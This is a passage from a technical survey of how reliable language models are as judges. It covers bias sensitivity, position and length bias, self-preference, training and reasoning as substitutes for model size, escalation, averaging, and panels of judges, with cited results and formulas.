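Adding a feature to a response can accidentally improve it. When a user wrote "I want to argue with you", the rewriting model turned the worse response into a well-organised guide to debating, which was more useful than the originally better one. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro recheck the rewritten pairs and those with identity statements, and dropped any where its choice no longer matched the human preference. That left 4,504 pairs across the 12 biases. Two doctoral students examined 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95 had the intended feature and that the originally better response was still better in 97.

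The bias sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{number of pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it}}{\text{number of pairs judged correctly before the change}}$$

A judge that gets 80 of 100 pairs right, then gets 20 of those 80 wrong once the feature is added, has a rate of 25%. Pairs that the judge misjudged from the start don't count, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the measure. These are the results for the prompted judges:

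| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | BSR, all biases | BSR, length | BSR, formatting | BSR, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 81.8% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 78.5% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 79.3% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4% | 78.2% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
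| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 36.2% | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 47.6% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% |

The more accurate judges were harder to distract overall, but formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet about as often as it misled Qwen3-8B.

The sensitivity rate also reflects plain instability, because a judge that is inconsistent on close pairs will sometimes change its verdict whatever the researchers add. If the added features didn't bias the judge, about as many verdicts would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The numbers were fairly close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 384 verdicts turning wrong and 291 turning right, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo they were 1,087 and 118. The sensitivity rates therefore understate the difference between the two judges. The added features lowered Claude's accuracy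 by about 2 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by more than 21, to below chance.

The position test also misses judges that favour the second response, because it puts the better response first and then moves it to second. The smallest Qwen3.5 models mostly chose the second response, so they would have looked robust.

### Larger judges, after training

None of this isolates the effect of size, because the prompted judges in JudgeBiasBench include no two sizes from one model generation. Zhou and colleagues did compare Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but they first trained them as judges on data that included responses with deliberately added distractions of the same 12 kinds. Among judges that write out a verdict, the larger ones were less swayed by the distractions and more accurate on four general benchmarks for evaluators. Preference models trained on similar data were about equally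 resistant at every size.

The result therefore shows how well models of different sizes resist distraction after being trained to do so. The larger models may have been more robust before the training, or they may have learned more from it. At 7 billion parameters, the training cut the sensitivity rate from 26.9% to 10.8%, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the same training without the distracting responses cut it only to 20.7%.

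Equally accurate models can also differ in how easily they are distracted. Two of the preference models tested were built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and each judged 83% of the unaltered pairs correctly, but one had a sensitivity rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to the more robust model's larger and better-filtered training data.

### Position and length in unaltered texts

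Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for bias without rewriting anything. They showed 21 judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. With every pair shown both ways, an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time, so they measured position bias as the distance from one half:

$$\text{position bias} = \left| P(\text{the answer in position A wins}) - 0.5 \right|$$

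Qwen3-8B had the highest position bias, 0.192, meaning that one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. It was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. As with the judges that ranked arguments, high repeatability did not rule out position bias.

For most of these judges, the developer does not disclose the parameter count. The nearest substitute for a size comparison is to set the more capable model in a range beside the cheaper one from the same generation:

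| More capable model | Cheaper model | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.002 and 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.004 and 0.015 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 0.045 and 0.047 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.053 and 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.083 and 0.013 |

The Google pair suggests that capability removes position bias, the latest OpenAI pair suggests the reverse, and in two of the other pairs the models hardly differ. A model's product tier is evidently a poor predictor of its position bias.

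Difficulty seems to matter more. Norman and colleagues also counted how often a verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The share of changed verdicts rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on the harder JudgeBench for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o mini. Both were weak judges on JudgeBench, while the two best judges there, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdicts less often on it than on MT-Bench. Plausibly, position decides the cases in which a judge can't tell which answer is right. If so, a larger model that solves more of the problems will show less position bias on them, even if its underlying preference for one position is the same.

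Studies disagree about how much length affects a judge's verdict. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was less than 0.011 for every judge, which is indistinguishable from zero with 2,391 comparisons. This is surprising, because longer answers are often more complete, so even a fair judge would choose them somewhat more often. In JudgeBiasBench, by contrast, lengthening the worse response and trimming the better one overturned between 11% and 66% of the prompted judges' correct verdicts. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring the effect, so their result is a weak reason to drop length controls.

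### Why a model might favour its own text

The usual explanation for self-preference starts from the probability that a language model assigns to a text, which GPTScore uses as a measure of quality. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to the model, averaged over its $m$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}(h) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t})\right)$$

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token one tenth. A model mostly writes tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own text tends to have a low perplexity for it. A judge that rates probable text higher would therefore favour its own answers without recognising them as its own, and would also favour models that write similarly.

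The main evidence comes from Wataoka and colleagues. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports their findings that GPT-4 favoured its own output and that judges rated low-perplexity responses more highly than human evaluators did. The comparison with people matters because good writing is often predictable too. The link between low perplexity and higher ratings is still an association, and Nik Khah's experiment with short stories gives it little support. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories.

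If familiar wording causes self-preference, the preference should disappear when there is no wording to recognise. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with a task in which the models write nothing. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. The same models then scored all the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

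Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections of story ingredients higher average scores. But some models made selections that nearly every judge liked, and after the researchers adjusted for that and for each judge's severity, the advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. That figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With them included, the advantage was 0.18 points, but no longer significant when the analysis let it vary between judges. The result fits the idea that self-preference depends on wording, although a set of story ingredients is so unlike an ordinary answer that other differences could also explain it.

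Chae and colleagues then told the judges, truthfully or not, that a selection was "your own selection" or came from another language model. The judges scored selections labelled as their own about 0.4 points higher, regardless of who had made them. Believing that a selection is its own can therefore bias a judge, even when familiarity cannot.

Their review of earlier work mentions two further explanations for self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to the judge being unable to tell reliably which response is better.

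### Separating self-preference from quality

A strong model that often chooses its own answers may simply be right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove this possibility by comparing only responses of equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10, and two responses counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own response against its equals, in both orders. The bias is a difference between two rates:

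$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own response both times, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is the share of pairs of responses from two other models in which it both times chose the response designated in advance.

Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, nine significantly favoured others', and three showed no significant bias. Meituan's 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.229.

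A judge can have a bias near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B had a bias of −0.001 because it hardly ever chose the same response when the order of the two responses was swapped, whether that response was its own or another model's.

Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't cancel a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. When the judge wrote neither response in a pair, either can be the designated one, so a judge with firm verdicts will have a baseline of about one half whatever style it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would show a positive bias even if it treated all long answers alike. The method also depends on the two outside judges. If they overrate a model's responses, that model will seem to undervalue itself.

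Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from its own author with the average rank from the seven other judges:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

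Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, with 1 as the best, and $J$ is the number of judges. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, $D_{jq}$ is 3.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.32. Comparing rankings of the same answer exposes bias that a simple count of wins would miss in the two Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest and who mostly ranked them below the competition.

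The bias was about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges received no scoring criteria. Revealing the authors' names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. This seems to contradict the effect of labels on the story selections, but a model doesn't need to know its product name when it is told that an answer is its own. In simulated patient consultations, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

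This measure can't separate self-preference from a general preference for a style either. Training shapes both how a model writes and what it rewards, so a model that favours dense detail will write dense answers and rank them higher than other judges do. These judges did rank longer answers higher, with a doubling of length associated with a gain of 1.31 places. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting doctors' rankings, so it is also unclear whether the models' rankings of their own answers or the other judges' rankings were closer to clinical opinion.

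The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they tested different models and used different baselines. The first used an equal chance of winning, and the second used the opinion of the other judges. Together they show that self-preference is common in current models and varies greatly in strength, but not that every judge has it on every task.

Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges favoured AI-written clinical answers over human ones. The preference depended more on length and wording than on whether the judges could tell who had written the answers. Long answers still scored well when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

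### Self-preference within model families

Chen and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of sizes within a model family, using questions with checkable answers. In pairs where exactly one answer was right, they measured how often a judge that chose its own answer was correct. As Qwen2.5 increased from 7 to 72 billion parameters, this share rose from 94% to 97% on maths, from 69% to 84% on general knowledge and from 77% to 85% on programming. Most of the larger models' self-preference was therefore justified, though partly because their own answers were more often right to begin with.

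The pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and its rival's was right give a less favourable picture. The table shows how often each judge still chose its own, averaged over seven rival models and against GPT-4o alone:

| Judge | Maths, all rivals | Maths, GPT-4o | Knowledge, all rivals | Knowledge, GPT-4o | Programming, all rivals | Programming, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 36% | 54% | 59% | 47% | 58% |
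| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 51% | 64% | 14% | 48% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 23% | 68% | 31% | 54% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% | 33% | 76% | 27% | 50% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 53% | 74% | 21% | 63% | 58% |

On average, the larger models were more likely to favor their own answers when those answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference and see it as a sign of overconfidence, but note that larger models also give fewer wrong answers.

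The averages are unreliable, however, because they give each rival equal weight regardless of how many cases it contributes. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the seven rivals. All five were much weaker models that seldom solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each of those 100% rates must rest on few cases. Against GPT-4o, a strong rival, the rate does not rise steadily with model size on any of the three subjects.

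Some of the paper's figures also conflict. In one table, Qwen2.5-3B chose its own maths answer over Mistral-7B's only when its own was right, but in another it chose its own in 71% of the cases where its own was wrong. Different treatment of ties might explain this, but the conflict makes small differences in the table above hard to trust.

Even a real rise would not necessarily mean that larger models favour themselves more. The problems that a 72-billion-parameter model still gets wrong are harder than those a 7-billion-parameter model gets wrong, and a judge that misreads a problem as it did when answering will approve the resulting wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Ruling this out would require other judges of similar ability to assess the same pairs. If they chose the wrong answer just as often, the cause would be the answer's plausibility, not its authorship.

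Other model families in the same study show a weaker trend or none. From the 8-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama 3.1, the rate rose from 30% to 39% on maths and by 4 points or less on the other two subjects. From the 9-billion to the 27-billion version of Gemma 2, it rose from 57% to 64% on maths and fell slightly on the other two.

Yang and colleagues' tests on responses of equal quality include one clean comparison of model size. Gemma 3 had a self-preference bias of 0.181 at 12 billion parameters and 0.152 at 27 billion, a difference well within the margin of error. The bias differed far more between two versions of DeepSeek-V3 that both have 671 billion parameters, from 0.024 in the March 2025 release to 0.226 in the later V3.2.

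These same-family data support the claim that larger Qwen2.5 models more often chose their own answer when it was wrong, at least against weaker rivals. They do not show that self-preference in general grows or shrinks with parameter count.

The medical study suggests that larger models may favour their own answers more, but the models' sizes are undisclosed, so this assumes that the more capable models are larger. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself more than the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra (2.94 places against 2.22), and Claude Opus 5 more than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.97 against 0.65). Opus 5 had little room to show a stronger bias, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average and it placed them first almost every time.

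## Training, reasoning and averaging as substitutes for size

An evaluator can train a small judge on labelled examples, let it reason before it answers, or ask it several times and average the results, instead of using a larger judge. These methods address different weaknesses, so how well each replaces size depends on why the small judge fails.

### Training a judge to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest training experiment across model sizes in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained eight models to predict which of two research papers has more citations. Both papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, and the model saw only their titles, abstracts and publication dates. The citation-based labels measure how much attention a paper got from other researchers, which depends partly on its quality but also on how fashionable its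 topic is.

The researchers used reinforcement learning on 720,341 pairs. For each pair, the model wrote eight attempts, each with reasoning and a choice. An attempt earned 1 if its choice matched the citation counts and 0 otherwise. Training made the successful attempts more likely.

In the tests, a judge scored a point only if it chose the right paper in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the same position would score zero. These are the results on 1,000 pairs:

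| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3% | 57.9% |

The trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge beat the untrained 30-billion one by 7.6 points. The trained 30-billion judge did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which scored 81.6%.

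Larger models still did better after training on labels that defined the target. Trained Qwen2.5 judges improved by almost 20 points between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, with more than half of the gain coming from the first doubling. The last step, from 14 to 32 billion, added 1.6 points, which could be chance. In Qwen3, training cut the larger model's lead over the dense 4-billion-parameter model from 11.6 points to 5.4. The larger model has fewer active parameters, so its lead does not come from more computation per token. It may come from more stored knowledge of the research topics, since recall of scholarly references also rises with total parameter count.

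The scores before training partly measure position bias. If $r_2$ is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and $r_1$ the share that it gets right in only one, its ordinary accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = r_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} r_1$$

For the untrained Qwen3-4B, $r_2$ is 58.1%, so its ordinary accuracy could be from 58% to 79%, depending on how it got the other pairs wrong. Some of the 19-point gain from training may therefore come from learning to ignore the order of the papers. The gain does not come from learning what the labels measure, because the model was asked outright which paper had more citations. In Cao and colleagues' tests of reweighting and fine-tuning, by contrast, the untrained judges had to guess what each dataset's labels measured.

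Training worked as a substitute for size mainly on material like the training data. On papers published in 2025, after the training set ended, the 4-billion and 30-billion Qwen3 judges scored 80.9% and 83.1%, so they had not simply memorised citation counts. When Tong and colleagues trained the 4-billion judge on computer science alone, it roughly matched the untrained 30-billion one in the other fields. But on 160 pairs of biology papers, which the full training set barely covered, training raised the smaller judge only from 53.1% to 56.3%, while the untrained 30-billion model scored 65.0%. The sample is small, but it suggests that training may not replace size when a judge evaluates unfamiliar subjects.

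The choice of starting model also matters. After the same training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Tong and colleagues used 64 high-end GPUs to train the models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and 128 for those of 14 billion or more. That expense makes sense only for a judge that will be used heavily. Their labels were also unusually cheap because the citations already existed. A school that wants a judge for its own essays has no similar source of cheap labels.

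### Small decision models and escalation

Another kind of trained judge, the decision model, saves money by generating no text. It reads a text and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass. Subramanian (*To Jev or Not to Jev*, 2026) tested 14 of these models on judging tasks and compared sizes within one open family, Kev, which is built on Qwen3.5. Kev's training data consisted mostly of classification tasks and contained no human preferences.

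| Model | JudgeBench (correctness) | LLMBar (instruction following) | RewardBench 2 (best of four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Kev-0.8B | 54.0% | 48.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base, without Kev's training | 60.9% | 49.9% | 60.7% |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% |
| Kev-9B | 69.1% | 74.7% | 58.0% |

The smallest model scored close to chance. Going from 4 to 9 billion parameters added 0.7 to 2.9 points, or 0.3 to 2 points when the models answered a checklist about each response instead of choosing between responses. Kev's training added 22 points on LLMBar, far more than the larger model did, but nothing on RewardBench 2. The comparison overstates the benefit of the training, because the base model is a raw text predictor. The ordinary assistant version of Qwen3.5-4B, prompted to give a verdict without reasoning, scored 65.6%, 67.3% and 72.3% on the three benchmarks,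 so ordinary assistant training had evidently supplied much of the same skill.

A small judge can also hand its uncertain cases to a larger one. It judges every item first, and any verdict whose probability falls below a threshold goes to the larger judge. If the small judge costs a fraction $c$ of what the large one costs, and a share $e$ of the items moves up, then

$$\text{relative cost} = c + e$$

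The saving depends on whether the small judge is unsure in the cases that it gets wrong. Subramanian used Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning as the larger judge, and compared Kev-4B with pplx-decider, a 27-billion-parameter decision model from Perplexity:

| First judge | Benchmark | First judge alone | Share escalated | After escalation | Opus alone | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 65.3% | 67% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 70% |
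| pplx-decider (27B) | JudgeBench | 81.5% | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 43% |
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 78.2% | 80% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 83% |
| pplx-decider (27B) | LLMBar | 90.0% | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 21% |

Kev-4B's confidence helped somewhat in choosing which JudgeBench items to escalate, since escalating the same share at random would have given only 84.9%. But it still escalated most items, whereas the stronger first judge escalated far fewer. The two models have different developers and training, so size may not fully explain the difference.

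*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an earlier study of TypeSafe's closed decision model Jev, shows why escalation can work. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 had an advantage only on the items where Jev was unsure. Where Jev's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that Jev got wrong. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would have kept 3,744 of Jev's verdicts and escalated 1,106 to GPT-6.

The right threshold varies with the material. In Subramanian's test on RewardBench 2, a threshold chosen on a small development set escalated none of Jev's verdicts, so accuracy stayed at 82.0%, while Opus alone reached 90.5%. Escalation also improves accuracy only if the larger judge is better at the task. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, all the judges tested alongside Jev were near chance at evaluating prose without a reference answer, and Jev's confidence on that task was almost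 no help in predicting whether it was right.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, so the same weights can judge in either mode. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two modes at three model sizes on the four parts of RewardBench, with every pair of responses shown in both orders. Each cell below gives accuracy without reasoning, then accuracy with it, followed in brackets by the computation used with reasoning as a multiple of that used without it.

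| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% (1.4×) | 44.5% → 46.6% (1.7×) | 47.8% → 48.1% (1.4×) | 51.5% → 70.3% (4.3×) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% (1.3×) | 46.6% → 60.1% (1.6×) | 71.6% → 71.7% (1.3×) | 65.8% → 86.9% (2.9×) |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% (1.5×) | 60.1% → 78.8% (1.9×) | 84.2% → 87.7% (1.5×) | 77.1% → 96.1% (2.5×) |

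These figures allow a rough comparison of reasoning with size. Computation per token is about proportional to parameter count in a dense model, so without reasoning, the 4-billion model uses about 2.4 times as much computation as the 1.7-billion one. On reasoning problems, the smaller model with reasoning scored 10 points higher than the larger one without it, using about a fifth more computation. On hard chat the two tied, and the smaller model used about two-thirds as much computation as the larger one. On safety, which mostly tests whether a judge can tell when a refusal is appropriate, the larger model scored 12.5 points higher because reasoning did not improve the smaller one's score.

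Reasoning also requires a minimum model size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety even with reasoning. Reasoning brought larger gains on hard chat at 4 billion parameters than at 1.7 billion, so model size and reasoning can reinforce each other.

Reasoning helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. To check the answer to the tank problem without writing anything down, a judge has to find both 160 and 120 litres within that fixed amount. If it can write "160 litres remain after the first step", it can start the second calculation from that result. A smaller model can do less per token than a larger one, but it may reach the same answer by writing more tokens.

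Reasoning adds less when both replies are correct, because there is nothing left to calculate. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, but on safety and knowledge it helped only slightly and sometimes made the judgements worse. In some of the failures they examined, the judge's reasoning introduced irrelevant considerations that changed its verdict.

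Jayarao and colleagues' study shows the same pattern in individual pairs. On reasoning problems, the reasoning judge alone was right on 16.6% of pairs, and the direct judge alone on 1.7%. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so reasoning corrected only slightly more verdicts than it spoiled. For safety, telling the judge the policy was more useful than reasoning. A list of criteria raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 95.3% without reasoning.

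Subramanian's tests include both kinds of task. In single calls, Qwen3.5-4B scored 62.9% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 84.0% with it, level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Kev gained far less by going from 4 to 9 billion parameters. But when GPT-5.6 rated how helpful responses were, its correlation with human ratings was 0.431 without reasoning and 0.432 with it. The human labels do not fully explain the lack of improvement, because some decision models reached nearly 0.50, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Reasoning also made no clear difference to the scoring of journal articles.

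Reasoning can increase the time per verdict by more than it increases computation, because a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to write its reasoning one token at a time. On a laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per verdict with reasoning, while Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds. Even then, the 4,000-token limit cut the reasoning short on 63% of the JudgeBench pairs.

Larger models seem to depend less on written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing whether to use reasoning for each pair offered less possible gain for larger judges, because they were already more accurate without reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, on hard pairs, judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent when they had to answer directly, whereas the far larger DeepSeek-V3 stayed as consistent or improved. This second finding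 is weaker evidence because the two models come from different developers and the test measured consistency rather than accuracy.

Another model can work out the answer instead. When GPT-5.6 supplied a reference answer, Kev-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. This saves the most money when there are many responses to the same question. To pick a correct response from 16, GPT-5.6 wrote one reference and Kev-4B compared each response with it, at a cost of $0.0049 per question. Having GPT-5.6 score all 16 with reasoning cost $0.0827. The cheaper method succeeded 87.2% of the time and the more expensive one 91.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, a reference can mislead the judge when there are many good answers. On tasks with precise formatting instructions, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

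### What averaging can remove

Suppose a judge scores the same text $k$ times. Each score is

$$s_i = q + b + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $q$ is the score the text deserves, $b$ is an error that the judge repeats on every reading, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent from one reading to the next. The average score $\bar{s}$ then has an expected squared error of

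$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{s} - q)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging repeated scores reduces a judge's random error but not its consistent bias. If a small judge overrates a text by 0.4 points every time and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a single score has a typical error of 0.64 points. Averaging five scores reduces this to 0.46, but averaging more cannot bring it below 0.40.

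A larger judge with the same random error might overrate the text by only 0.2 points. One of its scores has a typical error of 0.54, so the average of five readings by the small judge is more accurate than one reading by the large judge. Averaging five readings by the large judge lowers its error to 0.30, which the small judge can't reach with any number of readings. Averaging can therefore make up for a smaller model only while random error is the main problem. In journal scoring, Gemma 3 27B had so little random error that averaging barely helped.

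Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements can reduce accuracy. A majority of five votes raises accuracy from 70% to 84% on a pair where the judge usually picks the right text, but lowers it from 30% to 16% on a pair where the judge usually picks the wrong one. Voting therefore improves overall accuracy only if the judge favours the right text on enough pairs. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, derive a similar result for judges that select one answer from many. If the judge's standard is far enough from the right one, more candidates can make the selected answer worse.

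Jayarao and colleagues also tried combining three verdicts, which tripled the computation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points over the four parts of RewardBench. Reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used less computation than combining verdicts.

Averaging over both orders of the texts works better than repeating the same prompt because it cancels position bias, which recurs with each repetition. When Subramanian averaged Kev-4B's probabilities over both orders, the model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 66.6% on JudgeBench and by about 2 points on each of three other benchmarks. Using three wordings of the question in both orders took six calls instead of two, but changed accuracy by only −1.9 to +1.6 points compared with the swap alone.

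### Panels of judges

A panel of different models might seem to avoid the problem, since a mistake that one model repeats may not trouble another. That depends on how often their errors coincide. If every judge's error has variance $v$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right) = \frac{v}{k_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

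$k_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance. It equals $k$ when there is no correlation, but if the correlation $\rho$ is positive, it cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however large the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones, and adding any number of similar judges would raise that to only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B alone. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

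These tasks are narrower than judging the quality of a text, but Kohli found a similar effective panel size, 2.0, on pairs from RewardBench. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat larger effective panel of 3.51 for ten open-weight judges on that benchmark, with an average error correlation of 0.206. Treating all the votes as independent can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. In one example from that paper, 1,000 votes on 100 pairs gave a test statistic of 2.03, just past the usual threshold for significance. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, below the threshold.

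A panel can still help someone who doesn't know which judge is best avoid relying on a bad one. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models from different developers outperformed single large judges on six datasets. That result is compatible with Kohli's, because Kohli compared the panel with its best member, chosen after the results were in.

A panel drawn from one family offers less of this protection because its members share much of their training and so are likely to share many mistakes. Neither study reports figures for such a panel, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* notes that model family alone does not explain shared errors. But if the correlation were 0.6, about the highest that Kohli found between any two judges, three siblings would be worth 1.4 independent judges and five would be worth 1.5. The smaller siblings are also usually less accurate,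 and in a simple majority vote they can outvote the largest. Most users with a single family to choose from would do better to run its most accurate affordable model in both orders.

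## Forecasting the accuracy of larger judges

A user who has measured a judge's accuracy at several sizes can try to predict the accuracy of a larger one by fitting a curve to accuracy against parameter count and extending it. This curve shows how often the judge matches the reference labels, some of which are wrong.

### How wrong labels flatten a curve

Suppose that a share $e$ of two-way labels is wrong at random. A judge with true accuracy $a$ matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because there are only two options:

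$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and a perfect judge scores 80%. A real gain of 10 points shows up as 6, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many test pairs.

The distortion matters most for forecasts. In this invented example, the judge's true error rate halves with each tenfold increase in size, and 20% of the labels are wrong. The last column extends a power law, a constant percentage fall in error per tenfold increase, from the first two measured values:

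| Size | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Forecast from the first two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80% | 68% | – |
| 10× | 90% | 74% | – |
| 100× | 95% | 77% | 78.9% |
| 1,000× | 97.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% |

The judge improves as regularly as before, but its measured accuracy levels off, and the forecast exceeds the 80% that a perfect judge would score. Adding a fixed error floor to the curve solves this in principle, but four or five model sizes are too few to estimate both the floor and the rate of improvement, so it is better to measure the floor separately.

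Wrong labels are rarely spread evenly, and they hide more of a judge's improvement when they cluster on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs are clear and correctly labelled, while 40% of the labels on the other half are wrong. Overall, 20% of the labels are still wrong. A judge that is perfect on the clear pairs and right on 80% of the close ones has a true accuracy of 90% but scores 78%. A perfect judge would score only 2 points higher.

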